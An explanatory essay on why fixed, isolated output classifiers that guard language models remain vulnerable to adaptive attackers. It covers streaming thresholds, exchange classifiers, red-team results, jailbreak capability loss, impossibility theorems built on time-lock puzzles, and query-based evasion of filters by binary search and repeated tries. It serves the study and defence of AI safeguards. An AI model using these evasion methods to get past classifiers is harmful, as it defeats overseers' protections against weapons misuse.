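# Why Fixed Output Classifiers Fail Against Adaptive Attackers

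## What an output classifier is, and what isolating it prevents

An output classifier is a separate model that scores a language model's response and blocks it when the score passes a threshold. AI companies add such classifiers because safety training, which teaches the language model to refuse dangerous requests, does not hold up well on its own. Users keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to produce what its safeguards should prevent. An occasional jailbreak is an embarrassment on most topics, but one that produces instructions for making chemical or biological weapons could be far worse, so a second check seems sensible there.

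The second check, the output classifier, also seems to be out of the attacker's reach. Users send prompts to the language model, not to the classifier, and they cannot see the classifier's scores or change its parameters. If a jailbreak works by persuading the model, it is hard to see how one could work on a classifier that users cannot prompt. The strength of this argument depends on how the system handles a request, so it helps to follow one from start to finish.

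### From prompt to verdict

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) described the first of a line of classifiers that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has since put into its products. The system had an input classifier and an output classifier. The input classifier reads the user's prompt and can block it. If the prompt passes, the language model writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the user sees the text as it arrives. The output classifier reads the same text and, after each token, estimates the probability, as a score between 0 and 1, that the complete response will be harmful. If the score reaches a threshold, the system stops the stream; otherwise, the user receives the whole response. The decision to block or allow is called the verdict.

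Write y for the response, s(y) for its score and t for the threshold. The rule is then:

block when s(y) ≥ t

With streaming, the system applies this rule to every prefix of the response (the first token, the first two tokens, and so on). The whole response gets through only if every score stays below t, so s(y) is in effect the maximum of these scores. One sufficiently suspicious passage is therefore enough to end the response, even if the rest is harmless.

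When a response is streamed, the user has already read whatever came before the output classifier stopped it. To measure how much this matters, Sharma and colleagues took responses to jailbreak attempts, truncated them where the classifier would have stopped the stream, and had a language model check the remaining text. In 1.17% of attempts, the cut came too late. They also found a bug in their test deployment, outside the classifier itself, that let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the classifier had flagged a response.

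The user can still get a response after a block. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes an arrangement in which a user of Claude Fable 5, a strong model, is told about the block and gets an answer from a weaker model instead.

### Where to put the threshold

A classifier makes two kinds of mistake: misses, where it allows a harmful text, and false alarms, where it blocks a harmless one. Moving t to reduce one kind can increase the other. In a made-up example, five harmful responses score 0.35, 0.55, 0.72, 0.88 and 0.97, and five harmless ones score 0.02, 0.08, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.61.

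| Threshold t | Misses (of 5 harmful) | False alarms (of 5 harmless) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 0 |

No row has two zeros, and no other value of t would produce such a row. The harmless response at 0.61 outscores two of the harmful ones, so any threshold low enough to catch those two also blocks it. Removing the overlap requires a better scoring model, because changing the threshold only changes which mistakes the classifier makes.

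In practice developers choose t by deciding how many false alarms to accept, because nearly all traffic is harmless. Suppose one request in ten thousand is dangerous (again a made-up figure). A classifier with a false-alarm rate of 0.38% then blocks about 38 harmless requests for every dangerous one it receives. Sharma and colleagues therefore set limits on false alarms first. They tried many pairs of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. One limit was at most half a percentage point of extra false alarms on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. In the follow-up paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) likewise calibrated classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The miss rate therefore depends on the false-alarm rate developers accept,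 and they don't choose it directly.

Classifiers can be set to very different levels of strictness. Sharma and colleagues' prototype prioritized robustness and refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, a rate that would drive away most users. A later version, with a different constitution and a narrower target, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations. But refusals varied widely by content. The later classifiers blocked 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder set of science questions. False alarms are most common near the decision boundary, which separates the inputs a classifier blocks from those it allows, and advanced chemistry lies close to a boundary drawn around chemical weapons.

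Anthropic deliberately placed the boundary for Fable 5 well inside harmless territory, so the classifiers also block some requests that are probably benign. It calls these requests a "safety margin", which it can widen or narrow. At launch the margin covered almost all of biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company narrowed it by rewriting the rules that define the target, generating new training data from them and retraining the classifier, after which biology-related blocks fell by about 85%. Some of that drop came from moving the boundary. By Anthropic's account, some also came from a classifier that better distinguishes benign requests from ambiguous ones, an improvement that adjusting t could not have produced.

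### How Anthropic trains one

Sharma and colleagues built the scoring model starting from written rules, because a large set of labeled real conversations about chemical weapons isn't available and would be unpleasant to collect. Their rules, which they call a constitution, list in ordinary language what the classifier should block and what it should allow. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a plain-language companion to the research, gives the example that recipes for mustard are allowed and recipes for mustard gas are not.

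A language model without safety training then writes prompts across all the categories, and both harmful and harmless responses to each prompt. A second model removes accidental refusals. The pipeline then translates the examples into other languages, paraphrases them and recasts them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognise the content in different forms. Finally, the researchers add a pool of ordinary harmless queries collected from contractors, not from production traffic.

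Leaving out the harmless half of the constitution made the classifiers markedly worse at catching jailbreaks, even though that half contains no jailbreaks. This is probably because a classifier that gives high scores to innocent chemistry needs a high threshold to limit false alarms, and a high threshold lets more harmful text through.

The input and output classifiers are trained on the same kind of data but are built differently. The input classifier is a language model that answers a question about the prompt by predicting the next word. The output classifier has a small extra layer, called a value head, that converts the model's internal state at each token into a score. Sharma and colleagues found that the value head was somewhat less accurate than next-word prediction, but they used it because it made streaming simpler. Early in training, they used each token's score separately to keep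 learning stable. Over the first three quarters of the run, they gradually shifted to using the highest score so far, because the decision to stop a stream cannot be reversed.

Anthropic first used such classifiers in production in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic says the constitution by then also had a middle category for uses that touch on the threat but might be legitimate, and concedes that false alarms are inevitable.

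### Fixed is one thing, isolated another

Two properties of these systems tend to run together in discussion, and they protect against different things.

A fixed classifier's parameters and threshold do not change between updates, whatever users send. An isolated classifier is one that users cannot instruct, inspect or alter. A classifier can have either property without the other. If a company publishes its classifier's parameters and runs the same version for a year, the classifier is fixed but not isolated, because anyone can inspect a copy. If a company replaces its classifier every hour with a new one trained on data it commissions itself, the classifier is isolated but hardly counts as fixed.

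The case for isolation is strong. Language models are vulnerable to jailbreaks partly because companies train them to follow instructions, and many jailbreaks are unusual instructions. An output classifier only takes in text and outputs a number. Sharma and colleagues built theirs from a model that had not yet been trained as an assistant, because that starting point gave the best classification. As a result, it had no learned habit of complying with users for an attacker to exploit. An attacker who cannot see the parameters or the scores also cannot calculate which change of wording would lower a score, and one without access to the servers cannot raise t or switch the classifier off. Anthropic exempts some users from certain blocks, but only after vetting them, so a prompt cannot produce an exemption.

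A fixed classifier does not learn from its users between updates, which also prevents them from teaching it the wrong things. If it learned continuously, a patient attacker might corrupt its training data until it treated harmful text as normal.

A fixed classifier is also much easier to test. The same text always gets the same score, so engineers can measure false alarms before release, reproduce reported misses, and compare a new version with the old one on the same examples. In February 2025 Anthropic ran a week-long public challenge and deliberately left the classifiers unchanged throughout, so that any jailbreaks people found would be jailbreaks of that particular set.

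But the people in that challenge were adaptive attackers, who design or revise their attempts in light of the defence and its responses, and they received feedback from an automated grader. Reproducible scores on a stored set of examples do not establish how well a classifier will perform against such attackers. Researchers at Anthropic reported good results for a kind of classifier that needs less compute, but advised adaptive red-teaming (authorised attempts to break the system) before anyone took their figures at face value.

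### Never addressing the classifier

Isolation leaves an attacker only one way to influence the output classifier, which is through the text the language model produces. Given a user's prompt x, the model M produces a response y = M(x), and the classifier assigns that response a score s(y). The verdict therefore depends on s(M(x)), and the attacker controls only x.

This description fits only output classifiers. An input classifier reads the user's own words, x, directly. So does an exchange classifier, which judges the response together with its prompt. Cunningham and colleagues replaced Anthropic's separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier because, as Anthropic explained, a response can look benign by itself but plainly harmful next to its prompt. That added context is text the attacker wrote, so the exchange classifier loses some of the isolation that made the output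 classifier look so safe.

To get past the output classifier, the attacker needs a prompt x for which M(x) contains something harmful and s(M(x)) stays below t. In the table above, with t at 0.5, the harmful response that scores 0.35 passes even though nobody has instructed, inspected or altered the classifier. Isolating the classifier and keeping it fixed prevent an attacker from creating new mistakes in it, but don't remove the mistakes it already makes.

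Whether an attacker can exploit those mistakes depends partly on who controls the response y. The model writes it, but users can ask for a particular language, format, length or style.

What isolation prevents also depends on how much the classifier's verdict reveals. According to the 2025 version of Anthropic's developer guide *Handle streaming refusals*, a classifier block returned the partial text and a stop reason of "refusal", with no further message. By late 2026, Anthropic was also returning the policy category behind the block and a short explanation. The model's own refusals arrive as ordinary text, so a developer can tell whether the classifier or the model refused. Honest customers need this information to know why their software has stopped working, but an attacker receives it too and can use it to write the next prompt.

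## How users control the text a classifier sees

Users control much of a model's response, because a model that didn't follow requests for a shorter answer or a different format would be of little use. The better the model follows such requests, the closer the user comes to choosing the text the output classifier reads.

Much of this influence doesn't help the attacker. Anthropic trains its classifiers on translations and paraphrases, so they can often still detect harmful content after a change of language or style. A harmful response is harder to detect when the user's prompt changes what its words mean.

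### What a response means without its prompt

If a response reads, in full, "Yes, but only the second one," a reader needs to know the question to learn much from it, such as which of two train tickets is refundable. All conversation works this way, but people rarely notice because they usually know the question.

An output classifier scores a response without taking the prompt as input. Let h(x, y) be 1 if the response y gives harmful help to someone who knows the prompt x, and 0 otherwise. If two prompts, x₁ and x₂, lead to the same response y, with h(x₁, y) = 1 and h(x₂, y) = 0, the classifier gives y the same score in both conversations and gets one of them wrong, whatever the threshold.

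For illustration, suppose the same response y appears in 1,000 conversations and gives harmful help in 3 of them. Blocking it causes 997 false alarms, and allowing it causes 3 misses. In general, if a fraction p of the conversations containing y are harmful, any verdict based on y alone is wrong in at least a fraction min(p, 1 − p) of them. A better scoring model cannot lower this minimum, because the difference between the harmful and harmless cases lies outside the text it reads. It can help when harmful and harmless responses are different texts whose scores overlap.

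Long harmful responses rarely match harmless ones word for word, but an output classifier has nearly the same problem whenever a harmful response, seen without its prompt, looks much like an ordinary one. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) includes a test of whether an answer is acceptable that takes the prompt, the surrounding context and the result together, so an answer by itself is neither acceptable nor unacceptable.

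When Cunningham and colleagues tested Anthropic's earlier pairing of an input classifier with an output classifier, attackers sometimes got the model to write responses that nobody could interpret without the prompt. They also note that many disguised responses make sense on their own to a reader who looks closely enough. If the classifier misses a response that a knowledgeable reader could understand on its own, more training or a larger classifier might correct the error. Further training on responses alone won't help with those that no reader could understand without the prompt.

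Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) prove in *LLM Censorship* that, under two assumptions, either every possible output is harmful or none is. The first assumption is that the model can rewrite its output by any reversible rule the user gives it. The second is that a text counts as harmful if its recipient knows how to turn it back into a harmful text.

The proof is a counting argument that four texts can illustrate. Suppose A and B are acceptable, C and D are harmful, and some reversible rule turns C into A and D into B. A user who knows the rule can recover C from A and D from B, so giving that user A or B is as harmful as giving them C or D. A provider that does not know which rules its users have therefore cannot separate acceptable texts from harmful ones.

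The proof is valid, but its assumptions are generous to the attacker. It permits any rule, including one that just pairs a bread recipe with the instructions for a weapon. A user who has that rule already has the instructions, so they learn nothing about weapons from the recipe. Glukhov and colleagues accept that real attackers usually do not know the acceptable outputs in advance, and so need a general rule that works on text they have not yet seen. They also accept that models may fail to apply complicated rules correctly. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee for any classifier that judges responses alone, but experiments are needed to measure how much a real user can get out of a real model this way.

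### Letting the classifier read the prompt

The obvious remedy is an exchange classifier, which reads the whole conversation. Any rule the user wants the model to follow must appear there, because the model has no other way to learn it. The classifier therefore receives the same instructions as the model. It still has no access to what the user knows from elsewhere, including answers from other sessions.

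A classifier that sees both the prompt and the response can use each to interpret the other. Cunningham and colleagues found that some requests an input classifier had judged harmless became recognisable as harmful once the model started answering them.

They compared the two designs by red-teaming. Participants looked for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

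| | Input classifier plus output classifier | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per million queries | 18.7 | 8.8 |
| Attacks that answered all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Time to find such an attack (self-reported) | 27 hours on average | 100 hours |
| Model under guard | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |
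| Model reading the responses | a smaller internal model | Claude Haiku 3.5, fine-tuned |

The exchange classifier had fewer than half as many vulnerabilities per query as the other system. This evidence is weaker than the hundreds of thousands of queries suggest, because the comparison rests on only 15 vulnerabilities. The exchange classifier received about a quarter of the queries, so if the two systems were equally weak and each discovery were independent, there would still be about a one-in-four chance of finding two or fewer of the 15 in it. The 100-hour result also favors the exchange classifier, but it is a single observation.

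The systems also guarded different models. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because earlier work at Anthropic found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. If it does matter, the difference may have made attacks harder for the exchange classifier to catch, since a stronger model can follow more elaborate instructions.

The last row of the table is a bigger concern, because the older system used a small model to classify responses and the newer one used a larger model. Some of the improvement may therefore come from using a more capable model rather than from including the prompt, and this comparison cannot separate the two effects. The larger model is also why the exchange classifier needed about 50% more compute.

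Even so, the exchange classifier looks like the better design. The red-team result is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the argument from missing information, which does not depend on any experiment.

### What evasion costs the attacker

A user who makes the model write in a strange way also makes its task harder. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect in Claude Opus 4 using GPQA Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions. The model answered 74.2% correctly under normal conditions, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. Guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so the first attack left the model doing little better than guessing, and the second removed about half of its advantage. Neither attack used responses that make sense only with the prompt, so the figures do not directly measure how much that kind of evasion reduces accuracy.

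If losses of this size were typical, they could somewhat reassure developers, because an attacker who got past the classifier would get much worse scientific help from the model. Cunningham and colleagues were wary of this conclusion because the gap between the two attacks suggested that someone could find an attack with a smaller loss.

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice science questions. They measured the jailbreak tax, which is the share of its normal accuracy that a model loses when jailbroken. Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five, lost 33.1% on average. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when set to think for as long as it could.

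Much of the difference seems to come from how well a model can read the question. Many of the jailbreaks disguise it, and weaker models often fail to work out what it is. In transcripts from three of the models, success at recovering the question correlated strongly with correct answers (r = 0.793). A developer therefore can't treat the tax as a fixed property of an attack, because the tax is smaller when the same attack is used on a better model.

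An attacker cares more about how good the remaining help is than about the percentage lost. Under jailbreaks, Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking still outscored Sonnet 4.5 without any jailbreak on all five sets of questions. Someone who loses some performance by jailbreaking the newer model may therefore still get better help than someone using the older one freely.

The 7.7% figure may not generalize. Losses were larger on questions that needed more reasoning. Averaged over the models, they were 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on the biology questions of WMDP, a test that relies mostly on recall. In a preliminary experiment on an agentic task, where the model works through many steps by itself, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training by 40%. Building a weapon is presumably more like the agentic task than like a quiz. Zhu and colleagues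 also studied only one company's models and used harmless questions as a stand-in for harmful ones. For each jailbreak, they kept the best result from ten ways of asking, which an impatient attacker might not do.

Most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers, so the average capability loss mostly reflects attacks that would fail. When Zhu and colleagues tested the jailbreaks with 25 harmful biology prompts against Anthropic's deployed exchange classifier, most got almost nothing through. Those that succeeded more than half the time usually reduced the model's capability by about 10% to about a third. The exception was an automated attack that got 92–100% of the prompts past the classifier, depending on the model, and reduced capability by less than 5%. Versions of this attack that received lower classifier scores did not reduce the model's accuracy any further.

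A single attack that avoids the loss of capability is enough to remove this protection, because attackers can choose which method to use. Zhu and colleagues recommend that safety cases, the arguments developers make for why a system is safe enough to release, should not count on attacks meaningfully reducing a model's capability. The evidence here supports that advice, at least for question answering. The loss might still be large for long agentic work, but a developer would have to measure it for the particular model and attack.

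### The argument from undecidability

An exchange classifier may have all the relevant text and still fail to determine what it means. Computer scientists have long known that no general method can answer some questions of this kind. The best-known example in security is detecting computer viruses.

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, argued that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is a virus, meaning a program that infects other programs. Suppose such a procedure, D, exists. Then someone can write a program P that runs D on itself, infects other programs if D classifies P as harmless, and infects nothing if D classifies P as a virus. D is wrong in both cases, so no such D exists. A later journal article, Cohen (1987), *Computer Viruses*, argued more broadly that defence against viruses is infeasible in large classes of systems.

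Glukhov and colleagues extend this to language models, which can write programs on request. They rely on Rice's theorem, which concerns properties of what programs compute, such as "deletes the user's files". If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. No classifier can therefore block all malicious code and nothing else.

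The theorem rules out only perfect accuracy on every possible program. A detector could still be right about every program anyone has ever written and wrong about a few peculiar ones, or it could catch every virus but raise some false alarms. Cohen's program P also has to contain the detector D. P exists whether or not anyone can see D, but an attacker who faces an isolated classifier has no copy of D to put in P.

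Rice's theorem is about computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues concede that it does not strictly apply to real computers, or to models whose inputs and outputs have a maximum length. Much of what Anthropic's classifiers look for is also not code, so detecting it does not require predicting what an arbitrary program will do. Recognising a recipe for a nerve agent, for example, requires knowledge of chemistry.

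Antivirus software has been useful for decades despite Cohen's proof. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, summarizes the general lesson as "impossible doesn't mean hopeless". Undecidability is a reason to distrust anyone who promises a perfect classifier, but we can't use it to estimate how many misses a particular classifier will have or how hard they are to find.

### Filters with less computing time than the model

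A newer argument does not assume unlimited memory and instead considers filters that run in limited time. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) use cryptography to prove limits on filters that are outside the language model and read only text. Their Theorem 1 concerns input classifiers, which they call prompt filters. It can be stated informally as follows.

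For any source G of varied, innocent prompts, there are a language model M′ and a second source, G′, whose prompts can make M′ produce harmful outputs. Provided that time-lock puzzles exist, a prompt filter that needs much less time than M′ cannot tell whether a prompt came from G′ or from G.

The theorem assumes that the filter has no access to the model's weights (its internal parameters) when it evaluates a prompt. It also assumes that the filter must let innocent prompts through, since otherwise it could succeed by blocking everything, and that these prompts vary enough to leave room for a hidden message. Finally, it assumes that the filter has much less time than the model, and the puzzles rely on this premise.

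A time-lock puzzle is a way to lock a message quickly so that opening it takes a long time, even for someone with many computers. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed the standard design in 1996. The creator picks two secret primes p and q, publishes their product n along with a starting number r, and uses as the key the result of squaring r over and over, t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time:

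key = r^(2^t) mod n

If p = 7 and q = 11, then n = 77. With r = 2 and t = 6, someone who knows only n, r and t has to square six times in a row modulo n, which gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The creator, who knows the primes, computes (p − 1)(q − 1) = 60, reduces the exponent 2⁶ = 64 to its remainder after division by 60, which is 4, and gets 2⁴ = 16 at once. The saving is trivial here, but with enormous primes and a billion squarings, the creator still needs only a moment while everyone else has to work through the whole chain. Extra computers don't help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. No one has proved that there isn't a faster way, but cryptographers have looked for decades without finding one.

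The attacker in the proof of Theorem 1 hides a harmful request inside such a puzzle. To anyone without time to solve it, the locked request looks like a string of random bits. Programs that generate text use random bits to choose among plausible next words, so the attacker can replace those bits with the locked request and get a prompt that reads like any other. The model M′ can recover the bits from the words, solve the puzzle and answer the request. A filter can also recover the bits, but it runs out of time before it can solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish them from the random bits behind an innocent prompt. A filter that blocked these prompts would have to block innocent ones at nearly the same rate.

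An output classifier could still stop this attack because, after unlocking the request, M′ answers it in ordinary, readable text. Ball and colleagues therefore need a separate result, Theorem 4, for filters that read the model's response. Their "output filter" receives both the prompt and the response, which makes it an exchange classifier. A limit on exchange classifiers also applies to output classifiers, which receive only the response.

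Theorem 4, again stated informally, is that for every model M there are a model M′, about as fast as M, and a measure of harm H′ that rates the outputs of M′ as harmful. If time-lock puzzles exist, no efficient filter can tell the outputs of M′ from those of M, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. This time the model hides a locked message in its choice of words, and no feasible filter could unlock it. H′ is defined to unlock the message and rate the harm of its contents.

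Ball and colleagues use H′ to represent the world, in which the consequences of a text may take years to appear. They give the example of a complicated business plan that cuts costs by quietly steering the company away from certain kinds of client. Perhaps no one reading the plan today could tell that it does harm.

They also say that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. This limits Theorem 4 considerably. An expert can recognise readable instructions for making a nerve agent by reading them, and constitutional classifiers exist mainly to catch such instructions. The theorem is much more relevant to subtle or delayed harm, for which nobody has a good classifier anyway.

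Villa and colleagues extend the objection, arguing that a computable measure of harm would itself serve as a filter, so the proof has to use one that the filter cannot compute. The construction then works because M′ and H′ share a covert channel that the filter cannot detect. In effect, the attacker designs both the model and the standard of harm, which is a strange assumption because attackers in practice can only type prompts.

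Theorem 1 is less contrived, but it too depends on a model built for the purpose. Greg Gluch, one of its authors, taught it at MIT in April 2026. In *Lecture 18*, the notes from that class, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) write that the theorem does not show that an arbitrary deployed model can be jailbroken, because M′ is a new model wrapped around an honest one. The attacker and the model need no shared secret, so any user could trigger the harmful behaviour, but somebody must first build a model that looks for puzzles and solves them. The theorem also leaves open what a filter as powerful as the model could do.

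The formal theorem by Ball and colleagues covers filters whose running time is below t^ε, where t is roughly the model's time per token and ε is some number between 0 and 1. If t were a million steps and ε were one half (made-up values), the filter would have fewer than a thousand steps. Ball and colleagues defend the premise that the filter is weaker than the model by pointing out that companies use small models as filters to save time and money. But a classifier that does a tenth of the model's work may still be too slow for the theorem to apply.

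The theorems prove that there are models no fast external filter can make safe. Popular accounts have dropped most of the theorems' conditions. According to Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), the new argument shows that systems like ChatGPT's filters "can never be completely safe". That may well be true, but the theorems do not prove it of any particular system.

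Ball and colleagues reasonably defend their models against the charge of being contrived by noting that cryptographers have often dismissed a theoretical weakness as artificial before someone exploited it. In 2016, for example, a thief stole over 60 million dollars through a flaw in contracts on the Ethereum blockchain that had seemed to be only of theoretical interest. Real models already do something similar to M′ when they decode a disguised question and answer it, as many did in Zhu and colleagues' tests. The resemblance is only loose, because those disguises are not time-lock puzzles and a sufficiently capable classifier could decode them.

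*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the later conference version of the work, includes experiments, but they do not close this gap. The researchers sent 1,097 jailbreak prompts through two small open classifiers, Llama Guard 2 and ShieldGemma, using each first on the input and then on the output. As input classifiers they let through 34% and 79% of the prompts, and as output classifiers they then let through between 59% and 90% of the responses. Ordinary misses are enough to explain these poor results.

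The theorems matter most to someone who has to filter a model they can't trust or inspect. For example, a regulator might want one external filter that works on every company's models, including any that a dishonest developer had tampered with. A single bad model is a sufficient counterexample here, even if someone built it deliberately. A company that guards a model it trained itself is in a better position, because it can inspect the model and has some reason to believe that it is not M′.

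Ball and colleagues conclude that filtering requires access to the model's internals and computing resources comparable to the model's own. This is well supported as a condition for a guarantee that holds for every possible model, but they did not prove that a company needs as much to stop most misuse of its own model. Anthropic's newer classifiers already read some of the guarded model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while writing, so they are no longer external filters of the kind the theorems describe.

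## How repeated trials find a fixed classifier's mistakes

An attacker who can shape the text an output classifier reads usually can't tell in advance which version will score below the threshold, so the obvious approach is to try one, see what happens, and try another. Computer scientists worked out the theory of this trial and error for spam filters, years before companies put classifiers on chatbots. Spam is the simpler case because the spammer writes exactly what the filter scores, as an attacker does with an input classifier.

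### What a spammer can learn from a filter

Suppose a spammer has written a message that sells well, but a filter blocks it. The spammer can open an account with the email provider, send altered versions to that account and see which ones arrive. Each test is a membership query, in which the attacker picks a text and learns which side of the decision boundary it is on, but not its score.

Alterations have a cost, since a message that no longer names the product won't sell much of it. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, represented this with a cost function. They describe a message as a list of n numbers, called features, which record such things as the words it contains. If xᵢ* is the value of feature i in the message the attacker would most like to send, and xᵢ is its value in the altered version, a linear cost function is

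cost(x) = c₁|x₁ − x₁*| + … + cₙ|xₙ − xₙ*|

where cᵢ is the price of changing feature i by one unit. The attacker wants the cheapest message that the filter allows. Without the cost function there would be no problem to solve, because any innocent email gets through.

Lowd and Meek call a family of classifiers "ACRE learnable" (for adversarial classifier reverse engineering) under a family of cost functions if some algorithm always finds the lowest-cost allowed message with a polynomial number of membership queries. The algorithm starts with one blocked message and one allowed message. The number of queries is polynomial if it grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of features and of the length of the descriptions of the classifier and the two messages, so it does not double with every added feature. If the algorithm always finds an allowed message within a factor k of the lowest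 cost, the family is ACRE k-learnable. Despite the name, the attacker needs only one low-cost message that the classifier allows, and does not have to reverse-engineer the whole classifier.

For the simplest filters, they prove that linear classifiers with continuous features are ACRE (1 + ε)-learnable under linear cost functions, for any small positive ε. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. Continuous features can take any value. With ε = 0.01, the attacker can find a message that gets past the filter at a cost at most 1% above the minimum.

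A toy filter with two features, a and b, shows how the proof works. It scores each message as 3a + b and blocks any that score above 6. The spammer's message has a = 2 and b = 2, so it scores 8 and has to lose 2 points. Each unit of change to either feature carries a penalty of 1, and the spammer wants the smallest total penalty. Lowering a by 2/3 removes the 2 points with a penalty of 2/3. Lowering only b would carry a penalty of 2, and lowering a by 1/3 and b by 1 would carry a penalty of 4/3. The spammer can always minimize the penalty by changing only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to penalty per unit, which here is a. If the penalty per unit were 4 for a and still 1 for b, the ratios would be 3/4 and 1, and the spammer should change b.

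The spammer doesn't know the weights or the threshold, but can find the boundary by binary search. A message with a = 0 and b = 2 passes and the original, with a = 2 and b = 2, does not, so the verdict must change between a = 0 and a = 2. The spammer tests the midpoint, a = 1, which passes, and then a = 1.5, which the filter blocks. Each query halves the remaining interval, so narrowing it from 2 to 0.01 takes log₂(2/0.01) ≈ 7.6, or 8 queries. The best passing message then has a ≈ 1.328, a reduction of 0.672, compared with the minimum needed, 0.667. Another 8 queries show that b would have to fall by about 2 if a stayed at 2.

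The full proof must also cover features that cannot get the message through by themselves. Lowd and Meek's algorithm first changes the blocked message into the allowed one, one feature at a time, until the verdict flips. It then measures the weights from a point close to the boundary. The principle is the same, and the algorithm still needs roughly a few queries per feature. At 8 queries each, a filter with 1,000 features would take about 8,000 queries, which is tedious by hand but easy for a program.

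### Curved boundaries and moving ones

Few modern classifiers are linear. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the result to classifiers that divide the space of messages into two sets, at least one of which is convex. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. These classifiers include linear filters and detectors that allow everything within a certain distance of normal traffic and block the rest.

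Polynomially many queries are again enough to find a message that evades the classifier with nearly the smallest possible change, provided that change is measured as a weighted sum like the one above. This is more surprising than the linear result because reconstructing a general convex boundary can take exponentially many queries, but Nelson and colleagues showed that the attacker doesn't need to reconstruct it.

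Their argument is easiest to follow when the blocked set is convex. All the messages that cost at most C form a diamond around the original, with two corners for each feature. If the filter blocks every corner, convexity implies that it blocks everything inside the diamond too. Two queries per feature are therefore enough to tell whether any message costing at most C gets through. In the toy filter, the corners at C = 1/2 score 6.5, 7.5, 8.5 and 9.5, and the filter blocks all four. At C = 1, the corner with a = 1 scores 5 and passes. The lowest cost is therefore between 1/2 and 1, and repeatedly halving that interval closes in on 2/3. The attacker ends up with a message close to the lowest cost after learning very little about the rest of the boundary.

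The result depends on how the attacker measures the size of a change to an input. Nelson and colleagues prove that if the attacker uses straight-line distance and the blocked set is convex, the number of queries needed for any fixed degree of approximation can grow exponentially with the number of features.

They also assume that the classifier does not adapt while the attacker is searching. Binary search needs this because each step relies on earlier verdicts still being correct. Suppose the spammer has narrowed a down to between 1.328 and 1.336 when the provider lowers the threshold from 6 to 5. The boundary moves to a = 1, outside that interval, and the message that used to pass, which scores 5.98, now fails. Halving the old interval further will never find a message that passes. The spammer has to widen the search again, but still knows that a matters more than b. If the provider had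 changed the weights as well, that might no longer be true.

The theorems in both papers cover fixed classifiers, and neither paper establishes how well such a search works against a filter that keeps changing. Lowd and Meek ask whether knowledge that defeats a classifier today will be useful tomorrow, and Nelson and colleagues list learners that adapt to the queries as an open problem.

The number of queries an attacker needs also depends on how unpredictable the boundary was at the start. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) considered an attacker who knows the task and the training method but not the training data, and who wants to do at least half as much damage as someone who knows the classifier fully. They proved a minimum number of queries, using the fact that q yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2^q cases. If no single plan of attack works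 against more than one in a thousand of the classifiers that training might have produced, an attacker needs at least 10 queries to succeed 99% of the time. If no plan works against more than one in a million, the minimum rises to only 20.

Some learning methods do much better than this. Głuch and Urbanke studied nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the label of the most similar training example. They proved that, on a simple two-dimensional task, the number of queries needed to attack one grows in proportion to the number of training examples, because knowing the boundary in one place reveals little about it elsewhere. They suggest that linear classifiers, and perhaps neural networks, are far less secure. But whatever an attacker learns by querying any fixed classifier remains true, because the classifier doesn't change.

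### The chance of a pass in many tries

An attacker can also succeed without learning anything from the verdicts. Suppose each new variant of a request has an independent probability p of producing a harmful response that the classifier allows. All n variants fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one pass is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each try has a probability of p = 0.001 of getting past the classifier, 100 tries give a 9.5% chance of at least one success, 1,000 give 63% and 3,000 give 95%. The tries have to produce different texts, but this is easy to arrange because a language model can give a different response each time someone sends the same prompt.

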